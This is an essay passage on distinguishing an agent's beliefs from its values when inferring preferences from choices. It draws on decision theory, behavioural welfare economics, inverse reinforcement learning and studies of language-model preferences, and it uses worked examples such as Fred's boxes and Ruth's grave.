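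Nesov points out that once the probabilities are fixed, adjusting the utilities can't produce every possible ranking. Suppose someone in a prize draw would rather win a house than a car, and a car than nothing, but would rather hear "you have won the car or nothing" than "you have won the house or nothing". They must think the house is less likely than the car, because otherwise "the house or nothing" would have the higher average utility. Their preferences don't show exactly how likely they think the house is.

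Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes preferences that allow only one set of probabilities from those that allow the wider transformation. Broome explains that the probabilities are unique if an agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because cV + d can then stay positive everywhere only if c is 0. But he says it isn't clear what would be special about such an agent's preferences. They would have no best or worst prospect, but the same can be true of an agent whose values are limited.

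Demski's *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* represents the transformation as a picture. Each event is an arrow, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability times its value on the vertical axis, so better events have steeper arrows. Rotating all the arrows together, without letting any reach the vertical, changes the events' probabilities but preserves their preference order.

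In his example, a traveller can take the left path or the right one and is equally likely to be in Left World or Right World. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. The traveller prefers to go left. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the traveller still prefers to go left, but going left now makes Right World about 75 percent likely.

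That is a strange thing to believe. One commenter objects that someone who thinks the two worlds are equally likely whatever they do has already ruled out the rotated description. Demski accepts that the result is peculiar but calls it a "counterintuitive fact". He agrees that axioms like Savage's rule out the rotation, but considers this cheating. The commenter is right if we know the traveller's beliefs, but if we know only their preferences, then to rule out the rotated description we have to assume that they don't see their own choice as evidence about which world they are in. That is usually sensible, but it assumes something about the traveller's beliefs, which we were trying to find out.

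### When the agent may not be rational

Jeffrey's theory assumes that the agent's preferences are coherent. Mindermann and Armstrong drop this assumption, which makes the ambiguity much worse. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes everything else that affects behaviour, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Fred's wish for a diamond is part of his reward function, and his guess about box A is part of his planner.

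Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof is that for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is, so an observer can combine this planner with any reward function. The table shows several of the possible ways to split Fred's behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

| What Fred wants | How he chooses |
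|---|---|
| A diamond | Sensibly, given his guess that it is in A |
| Nothing | He takes A whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does | He always takes the most rewarding action available |
| To do anything except what he does | He always takes the least rewarding action available |
| Not to have a diamond | As a sensible person would who wanted one and guessed it was in A |

The three middle rows are what Mindermann and Armstrong call degenerate splits. They fit everything Fred does without explaining any of it. The one in which he wants to do exactly what he does is an extreme version of strict reproduction, since it turns every choice he has ever made into an end in itself. The last row reverses both his wishes and his planner, and the two reversals cancel out.

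Mindermann and Armstrong also consider how much someone could lose by acting on a guess about the reward function. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any way of acting, some reward function makes the loss at least half the greatest loss possible. Observing the agent cannot rule out that reward function, because the agent's behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

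More observation does not help either, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, including after hearing any piece of news. If speaking counts as an action, this includes whatever Fred would say about diamonds. His words help only if we assume that his planner makes him say roughly what he thinks.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right split

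The natural response is to dismiss the degenerate splits as silly and choose the simplest explanation, as a scientist would. Mindermann and Armstrong call one split simpler than another if the shortest computer program that outputs it is shorter.

Applying a planner to a reward function gives the agent's behaviour and takes only a few more lines of code, so no split can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few more lines can also turn a program for the behaviour into any of the degenerate splits, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The degenerate splits are therefore always among the simplest.

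A wish for diamonds and a few beliefs about where they are may well be the shortest summary of Fred's lifetime of choices, but that doesn't favour the intended split. If the shortest program for his behaviour works by calculating where he thinks the diamonds are, the degenerate splits can use the same program and label the result differently. Reversing the intended split is just as simple, since it takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether Fred loves diamonds or hates them.

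The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a reward function take little code. In a language designed for the purpose, the intended split could be the shortest program. This gap in the proof offers little help, because someone would have to know the intended split to design such a language.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the intended split is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to describe people's biases in exact detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in a different order. These points make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. The case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture,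 because the reversed split is about as simple as the intended one, however complex they are.

A more important limit is that the theorem allows every possible planner, including ones that no living creature could have. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the work, discusses experiments by Evans and colleagues on simulated agents that walk to restaurants on a grid. Evans and colleagues inferred the agents' preferences fairly well, but they considered only six planners, none of them perverse. Even then, some results left open whether the agent was choosing almost at random or was of the naive type, which gives in to a nearby doughnut shop without having expected to. An agent that cares little which restaurant it reaches would also look almost random. So the observations narrowed down the combinations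 of planner and reward function but did not determine the reward function itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't count this as a criticism of the experiments, because nobody can infer preferences without some assumptions. People often agree about what someone wanted and where they went wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that they did not get from observation. Despite the theorem, we can reasonably dismiss the suspicion that Fred secretly hates diamonds, but our reason must come from what we assume about people like him, because his choices can't supply it.

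Not knowing how an agent turns its wants into actions is a more serious problem than the ambiguity created by the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation. For a coherent agent, the transformation changes how strong its preferences seem and how likely it seems to think things are, but never reverses a preference. It therefore poses no problem for a correction that leaves no relevant uncertainty. If we know nothing about how the agent turns its wants into actions, even that correction is unsafe, because past choices may not show whether the agent loves or hates diamonds, and the two kinds of agent would choose differently once told where the diamond is.

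### People who prize blue boxes

An agent may be unable to tell which of its preferences depended on belief, even by introspection. Suppose the people of a village prize blue boxes. Their ancestors could always trade a blue box to a jeweller for food, because each box had a diamond in it. The jeweller is long gone, and nobody in the village has heard of the diamonds. The villagers just like blue boxes and teach their children to look for them. Then a visitor discovers that boxes made in the last hundred years are empty.

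If the villagers want the boxes as a means to something else, the empty ones are worthless, and preferring them is a mistake that a better world model should correct. If they want the boxes for their own sake, the discovery changes nothing. Their past choices fit both possibilities, since they would have collected the boxes either way. Asking them doesn't settle the question either, because they never thought the boxes held diamonds and so will say they would still want a box without one.

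Replacing the villagers' probabilities while keeping their utilities does not change the preference, because no living villager has a false belief about what is in the boxes. All that remains of the fact that once made blue boxes worth having is a liking for them, so a method that corrects only false beliefs will leave that liking in place.

The visitor could tell the villagers the history and watch how they react. Some might decide that they had only ever wanted the boxes for the sake of food, and stop collecting them. Others might put the boxes on a shelf and be fonder of them than before. Allport would say that this second group's liking had become independent of its origin. But a villager who loses interest may have discovered that the boxes were always a means to food, or may have valued them for their own sake and stopped because the story was disappointing.

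It is also unclear how far back the visitor should trace the purpose of the boxes. If the boxes were a means to the diamonds, the diamonds were a means to food, and the ancestors presumably wanted food partly to stay alive and feed their children. A visitor who insisted on satisfying the original purpose would bring the villagers food, which they already have, and throw away their boxes.

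## What other evidence can separate beliefs from values

Fred may have chosen box A because he wants the diamond, because he likes the box, or both. Someone who can do more than watch him choose could give him new information, ask why he took the box, open both boxes, or look for occasions when he knew what he was getting. An agent studying its own past might also be able to read its old world model. Each method needs an assumption that choices alone can't justify, but most of these assumptions are easier to accept than an unsupported guess about what Fred wants.

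### Watching a ranking change

Let d be how much more Fred values a diamond than an empty box, a the strength of any liking for box A as such, and p his probability that the diamond is in A. Then

$$EU(A) - EU(B) = (2p - 1)\,d + a$$

Suppose someone gives Fred a series of hints that slowly lower p. If he wants the diamond and has no feelings about boxes, he switches to B when p falls below 0.5. If he also likes box A, he holds on longer, until p reaches

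$$p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{a}{2d}$$

If Fred switches at a probability of 0.4, he likes box A a fifth as much as he wants the diamond. If he keeps A even when certain it is empty, his liking for the box outweighs any wish for the diamond. Telling him the whole truth at once would show only which is stronger, while giving him hints measures their relative strength.

This works if Fred believes the hints, the observer knows how they change p, and they change nothing else. If Fred distrusts his informant, he will keep choosing A and appear to value the box itself. If the hints make him feel foolish, he may stop choosing a box he did like. One safeguard is to give him equally embarrassing news unrelated to diamonds, for example that his friends laugh at the colour of box A. If he stops choosing the box after that too, his first change of mind is poor evidence that he wanted diamonds.

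Nadia's reaction to news can't settle her case, because she would react to the bank's research the same way whether or not she had been optimistic about her café. We learn more from Fred's reaction because his record contains only one choice, and the hints reveal preferences that were missing from it.

An agent whose world model has just changed provides plenty of evidence about how its choices depend on its beliefs, but the effects of different discoveries are mixed together. If Fred learns at the same time that the diamond is in box B and that a thief stole it from his neighbour, and then walks away from both boxes, we can't tell which discovery changed his mind. Giving him the facts one at a time, in different orders, would help. A person can't unlearn a fact to repeat the experiment, but a program could repeat it from a saved copy of its earlier self.

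### Asking for beliefs and reasons

Asking Nadia how likely she thinks the café is to succeed would reveal a belief that her choices alone don't. If she says the odds are even and we take her at her word, only one set of values fits her preferences, and the bank can correct her ranking without ambiguity. This assumes that by "even odds" she means a probability of 0.5, and that she isn't trying to sound modest.

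An agent's reasons provide a different kind of evidence. The rational choice theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List treat preferences as resting on properties of the options. Only some of these properties motivate the agent at any time. The agent compares two options by their motivating properties, using a fixed ranking of bundles of properties. Two conditions support this account. First, the agent is indifferent between options with the same motivating properties. Second, when a further property starts to motivate the agent, its ranking of two options can change only if at least one of them has that property.

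Dietrich and List use the theory mainly to explain how preferences change when different things come to matter to someone. To find a mistake with it, an observer also needs a record of which properties the agent believed each option had. Fred's choice was mistaken if he wanted a diamond and believed box A contained one, but it didn't. If he stops wanting diamonds, his ranking of the boxes may also change, but the old ranking wasn't mistaken. The theory shows the observer what to find out, but the evidence must come from elsewhere, often from asking Fred.

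The economist Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, thinks we probably can't avoid relying to some extent on what people say about themselves, but he is much more willing to ask them whether they care about something than how much. That distinction seems sensible here, since Fred can probably tell us whether the contents of a box matter to him, even if he would struggle to say how much.

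A person asked for his reasons might still be wrong about them, or give the one that sounds best. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) provides recent evidence, from language models rather than people, of a gap between the preferences researchers elicit and those that guide behaviour. The researchers instructed models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, such as concern for the environment. They then measured the models' preferences with 15 established tests and had them play three games in which private gain conflicted with other goals. The preferences measured by the tests did not consistently predict play. Preferences and decision habits fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others, so the models' behaviour had a pattern that the tests missed. It would therefore help to check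 the reasons such a system gives against its behaviour.

### Opening the boxes

Bernheim gives an example very close to Fred's. Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both boxes earlier but misremembers, and thinks the yellow one holds bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she picks yellow. If she looked again, she would pick red.

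Bernheim calls her choice between closed boxes an indirect judgement, because it concerns things that lead to what she cares about. Her ranking of the fruit is a direct judgement. He thinks behavioural economics gives good reasons to distrust some indirect judgements but none to distrust direct ones. When an economist objects that somebody likes the wrong things, the objection is usually about a means or is just a difference of opinion about how to live.

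The obvious test for Fred is to open the boxes. The four invented sets of values below would all have led him to take box A when he gave it a probability of 0.8. In each set, an empty box B is worth 0.

| Value of a diamond | Liking for box A | Boxes closed | Box A with a diamond or box A empty | Box A empty or box B empty | Box A empty or box B with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | With | No preference | B |
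| 0 | 1 | A | No preference | A | A |
| 1 | 0.2 | A | With | A | B |
| −1 | 1 | A | Empty | A | A |

The last column shows the choice Fred faces once he learns the truth. His choice distinguishes a strong wish for the diamond from a strong liking for the box, but it doesn't show whether the diamond-lover is also a little fond of box A, or whether the box-lover dislikes diamonds. Offering him the same box with and without a diamond shows how he feels about diamonds, because nothing else differs. Offering him two empty boxes shows whether he prefers one box to the other. Together, these two comparisons distinguish all four Freds.

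We still assume that Fred picks what he wants when he can see everything. If he always took what he liked least, his choices would mislead us even with open boxes. But this assumption is much weaker than assuming that he chooses well in general.

Seeing inside the boxes may also not reveal the whole outcome. Bernheim points out that Norma may want satisfaction from the fruit, in which case apples and pears are also means to that end. Her choice between open boxes is then well informed only if she knows what it is like to eat each fruit, which she can't learn by looking at it.

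The act of choosing can also affect what someone chooses. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a person who divides a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. This person might be happiest if somebody else imposed a division that gave them the whole prize, because they could keep it without guilt. Offering to impose that division doesn't help, because they would then be responsible for accepting. So even if they always choose the equal split, we can't infer that they would be better off with it when someone else decides. Similarly, Fred might take the diamond in front of a jeweller only because leaving it would look odd.

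### Which choices deserve to count

Economists who want to judge people's welfare by their choices need a rule for choices like Norma's. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose one that does not require people's choices to be consistent. Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. They write this relation as P\* and prove that, under weak assumptions, it has no cycles.

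Suppose that on Monday, with both boxes closed, Fred took box A, which was empty. On Tuesday, with both boxes open, he took box B, which held a diamond. If both choices count, he has chosen each box over the other, and P\* doesn't rank them. If we set Monday's choice aside because he misunderstood what he was choosing, P\* ranks B above A. The ranking therefore depends on which choices we set aside. The rule never overrules a choice that counts, so any mistaken choice we fail to set aside will remain in the result as an apparent conflict.

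Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences, and then infer the true preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes. Bernheim objects that this is circular. He wants evidence that the person misunderstood how the options lead to outcomes, which can come from outside the choice. We know that Monday's boxes were closed and that Fred had never looked inside, and we may also know that a stranger had told him the diamond was in A. We can know all this without a theory of what he wants, but we do need to know that he cares about what is in the boxes. If he only wanted box A itself, his misunderstanding wouldn't matter. Bernheim accepts that every approach must make some judgment about which aspects of an outcome matter to people.

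In a footnote to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim mentions an alternative to discarding a mistaken choice. If someone thinks they are choosing from one set of options when they are really choosing from another, we can treat the choice as if it came from the set they had in mind. Norma's choice of the yellow box then becomes a choice of bananas over apples, which is true of her and useful to know. This is the economic version of belief-relative reproduction. It preserves information that discarding the choice would lose, but it requires us to know that Norma was thinking of bananas, not only that she was wrong about the yellow box.

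The choices people make when well informed can also be misleading evidence of their values, because those occasions may differ from others in more than what the person knows. Fred might see inside boxes only at his jeweller's, where he shops for presents. And if he learned about gemstones through years of study, the study may also have changed his taste.

### Fitting beliefs and preferences together

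Even with plenty of data, a statistician can't skip these separate tests and estimate beliefs and preferences together from choices alone. Rawat and Rust show why by counting the unknowns in a standard model of someone who makes a series of choices. With two situations and two possible actions, the choices yield only two probabilities, one for each situation, but the rewards, the beliefs about where each action leads and the person's degree of patience come to eleven unknowns.

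Without evidence about what people believe, researchers usually assume that their beliefs match the facts. This rules out in advance every mistake that a correction is meant to find. If the assumption is false, the mistakes can be misread as values. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits something relevant, the reward it learns can include the effects of the traveller's beliefs. In Fred's case, the model would learn a reward for box A.

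Researchers can also infer beliefs from choices when the goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players. We can safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so we can infer from where they serve how they think each direction affects their chances. We could do the same with Fred by offering him $10 for naming the box that holds the diamond. If he says A, we learn that he thinks it is there, as long as he wants the $10 equally whichever box is right.

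Two earlier experiments show what joint estimation and the known-goal method can do. Evans and colleagues used a program to estimate beliefs, preferences and a weakness for temptation together, and compared its results with people's judgements. In one test, 40 people explained why a character had walked past a closed noodle shop on the way to a vegetarian café. Many thought he had not known it was closed, and the three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the program and the people. In another, a character ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that he really preferred the café, and 54 percent of 50 people thought he did. These results show that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's, but not that they are correct, because the character had no real preferences to check them against.

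In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used a person's actions in tasks with known goals to infer how the person believes the controls behave. They then used those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. A single known task isn't enough, because any actions in it would be consistent with the person believing that every action leads straight to the goal. In simulations with a badly misinformed user, this method recovered accurate preferences. Estimating beliefs and preferences at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this method.

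Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to land a simulated spacecraft. The players crashed often, and their actions made more sense if they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. The program then translated each action into one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The test was small and used only one game, and the beliefs it dealt with were simple enough to describe with a few numbers.

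Abels and colleagues apply joint estimation to language models, estimating what a model values together with its shortcomings as a decision-maker, such as looking only one step ahead. This predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning. But they assume what each model expects its partner to do instead of inferring it, so the old difficulty of separating beliefs from values remains. If a model held back money because it wrongly expected its partner to cheat, they could mistake some of the effect of that false belief for selfishness.

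### What an evaluator's ratings can reveal

Lang and Forré state exactly when a person's beliefs and feedback are together enough to recover their values. Let R be the list of rewards the person attaches to the features of a behaviour. The table of believed features, 𝓔, turns R into the person's ratings, and the table of actual features, Λ, turns R into the true worth of every possible behaviour. The observer knows both tables and the ratings, and wants to work out the true worth of each behaviour.

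Suppose that two lists of rewards produce the same ratings. Their difference, R′, must make no difference to any rating, so 𝓔R′ = 0. The observer can't choose between the two lists, but this is harmless if they also agree about the true worth of everything. The values are therefore recoverable when

$$\mathcal{E}R' = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \Lambda R' = 0$$

for every difference R′ that the observer has not already ruled out. Lang and Forré call a description of the person's beliefs complete when it meets this condition. When it doesn't, the values of ΛR′ that remain are the ambiguity, meaning the errors that the observer could make about true worth without contradicting a single rating. One way to guarantee completeness is to check that the actual features of every behaviour are a weighted sum of feature lists that the person believed in at some point.

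Fred's boxes make a small example. Let the features be "contains the diamond" and "is box A", with rewards x and a, and suppose Fred rates each option with a number. If he gives box A a probability of 0.8, his ratings are

$$\text{rating of A} = 0.8x + a, \qquad \text{rating of B} = 0.2x$$

If he rates A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, then x must be 1 and a must be 0, so he wants the diamond and cares nothing for the box. If he had been certain that the diamond was in A, his rating of A would be x + a and his rating of B would be 0 whatever he wanted. Ratings of 1 and 0 would then fit both wanting only the diamond and liking only the box, which imply different values for box A, since it is actually empty. We can infer Fred's values from the two ratings because he has a slight doubt. If he had none, one more rating, of box A open and empty, would be enough.

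Lang and Forré give a larger example in which a child rates four stories. The stories' features are rule-breaking, jumps in the order of events, scariness and moral lessons.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Jumps in order | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 contain only jumps and moral lessons, so they give two equations with two unknowns, which solve to 2 for jumps and −1 for moral lessons. Story 3 then gives 1 for scariness, and story 1 gives −2 for rule-breaking. These four ratings are enough to predict what the child would think of any story made from these ingredients. Outside knowledge can replace some of the ratings. For example, if the observer already knew that the child's rewards for scariness and moral lessons were opposites, the rating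 of story 3 would be unnecessary.

In one example, an evaluator rates several pieces of computer code without noticing that one contains a security flaw. Because the evaluator falsely believes that none of the code is flawed, the ratings give no evidence of how bad the evaluator considers flaws, and even a reward list that treats flaws as desirable fits the ratings perfectly. If the observer adds a piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator does notice, the ambiguity disappears, even though the evaluator is still wrong about the earlier piece.

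The hard part is knowing what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré show that the observer can use a richer description than the true one, provided that it can express every combination of ratings and true worth that the true one allows. If the richer description is complete, any rewards that fit the ratings give the right answer. But extra features may add ambiguity and cannot remove it, so an observer who includes everything that might matter to the evaluator will need more ratings.

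Lang and Forré also point out that a description can fit everything and still be useless. For example, its only feature could be goodness, and the evaluator could believe that each behaviour has a certain amount of it. The observer could then fill in the table of actual features only by knowing how good each behaviour is, which is what they set out to discover. So the method relies on someone having chosen features that they can recognise without knowing what the evaluator values.

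### Reading the old model

An agent that still has a copy of its old world model may not need to infer which of its preferences depended on beliefs. Suppose a mechanical Fred keeps a table of probabilities, which lists 0.8 for box A, and a table of utilities, which lists 1 for the diamond and has no entry for either box. He can see from the tables that his preference for box A depended on a belief. He can also test this by changing the 0.8 to 0 in the copy and rerunning the old decision.

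This would settle Nadia's case too. If she were a machine with 0.5 stored in her table of probabilities, the bank would know which figure to replace. Two machines with the same preferences could need different corrections if they store those preferences differently. A correction replaces one set of probabilities with another, so it matters which numbers the machine has been treating as probabilities, by adjusting them to evidence and comparing them with how often things happen.

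For the same reason, the labels on the tables aren't enough to tell beliefs from values. A programmer could put a bonus for box A in a table called "beliefs". The agent should look at how it used each number. If evidence about the diamond's location changed a number and a change of taste didn't, the agent was using that number as a belief.

Many agents have no such tables. Rawat and Rust describe Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns a score for each action by trial and error and needs no model of where its actions lead. If such an agent has a score of 0.8 for taking box A, that could reflect either an 80 percent chance of something worth 1 or a certainty of something worth 0.8. If the agent kept a log of its training, it might work out what it had been rewarded for. If it has only the score, it can learn no more from a perfect view of its own memory than from its choices. Human habits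 seem to be similar, which is one reason the people who prize blue boxes can't find the answer by introspection.

Values can also be built into the old model's concepts. Suppose an agent values remedies, which its model defines as things that cure, and it classifies a certain herb as a remedy. When it learns that the herb cures nothing, it can look up the entry for "remedy", but it won't find the belief that the herb cures stored separately from the wish for cures. It has to decide whether it valued the things it called remedies or valued curing. The definition of "remedy" is a strong hint that it valued curing, much stronger than any hint in Fred's wish for his father's diamond.

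### A grave with the wrong name

Sometimes none of this evidence is enough. Suppose Ruth's brother drowned, and the authorities told her they had buried him in a churchyard on the coast. She has visited the grave every month for thirty years. Now a test shows that it holds another man, and nobody knows where her brother is.

Since learning that the grave is a stranger's, Ruth has sometimes gone to the churchyard and sometimes turned back at the gate. She may have turned back because she no longer had a reason to go, or because she was grieving. She says she went to be near her brother, but the grave was where she felt near him. When the outcome is fully described to her as visiting a stranger's grave where she has remembered her brother for thirty years, she doesn't know whether she wants it. She made her earlier visits without knowing the facts, so they don't show what she would choose if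 informed. When she searches her memories, she finds her brother and the churchyard together in all of them.

She may have valued the place or being near his remains, and she can keep both possibilities open. She can act when both support the same choice. For instance, neither gives her a reason to stop talking about him. Bernheim recommends a similar attitude to conflicting evidence about what something is worth to a person. If well-informed choices put its value anywhere between $3 and $5, he would say only that it is worth at least $3 and at most $5.

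Whether Ruth should keep the plot depends on which of the two possibilities is true. The lease is about to end, and if she doesn't renew it, the parish will clear the grave for good. Suppose that keeping the plot permanently would cost her 5, and that it is worth 8 to her if she values the place and 0 if she doesn't. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, renewing has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 − 5 = −1, so if she had to decide today, she should let the plot go.

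But suppose she can pay 1 for an extra year and decide then. Let q be the chance that the year will show her what she wants. If it shows that she values the place, she will renew and gain 8 − 5 = 3, and otherwise she will let the plot go. The extra year is worth

$$q \times 0.5 \times 3 - 1 = 1.5q - 1$$

which is positive if q is above two thirds. So it can be right to postpone an irreversible step even when taking it is better than ruling it out forever. It isn't always right, because waiting has a price, and a year that is unlikely to teach her anything isn't worth paying for.

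The calculation also assumes that a unit of value is the same size on both accounts of what Ruth wants, and no fact about her guarantees this. She could avoid the comparison by acting only where the two accounts agree, but then she would have no answer about the lease. Twelve more visits might also make her attached to the place for its own sake. She would then know what she wanted at the end of the year, but not what she had wanted at the beginning.
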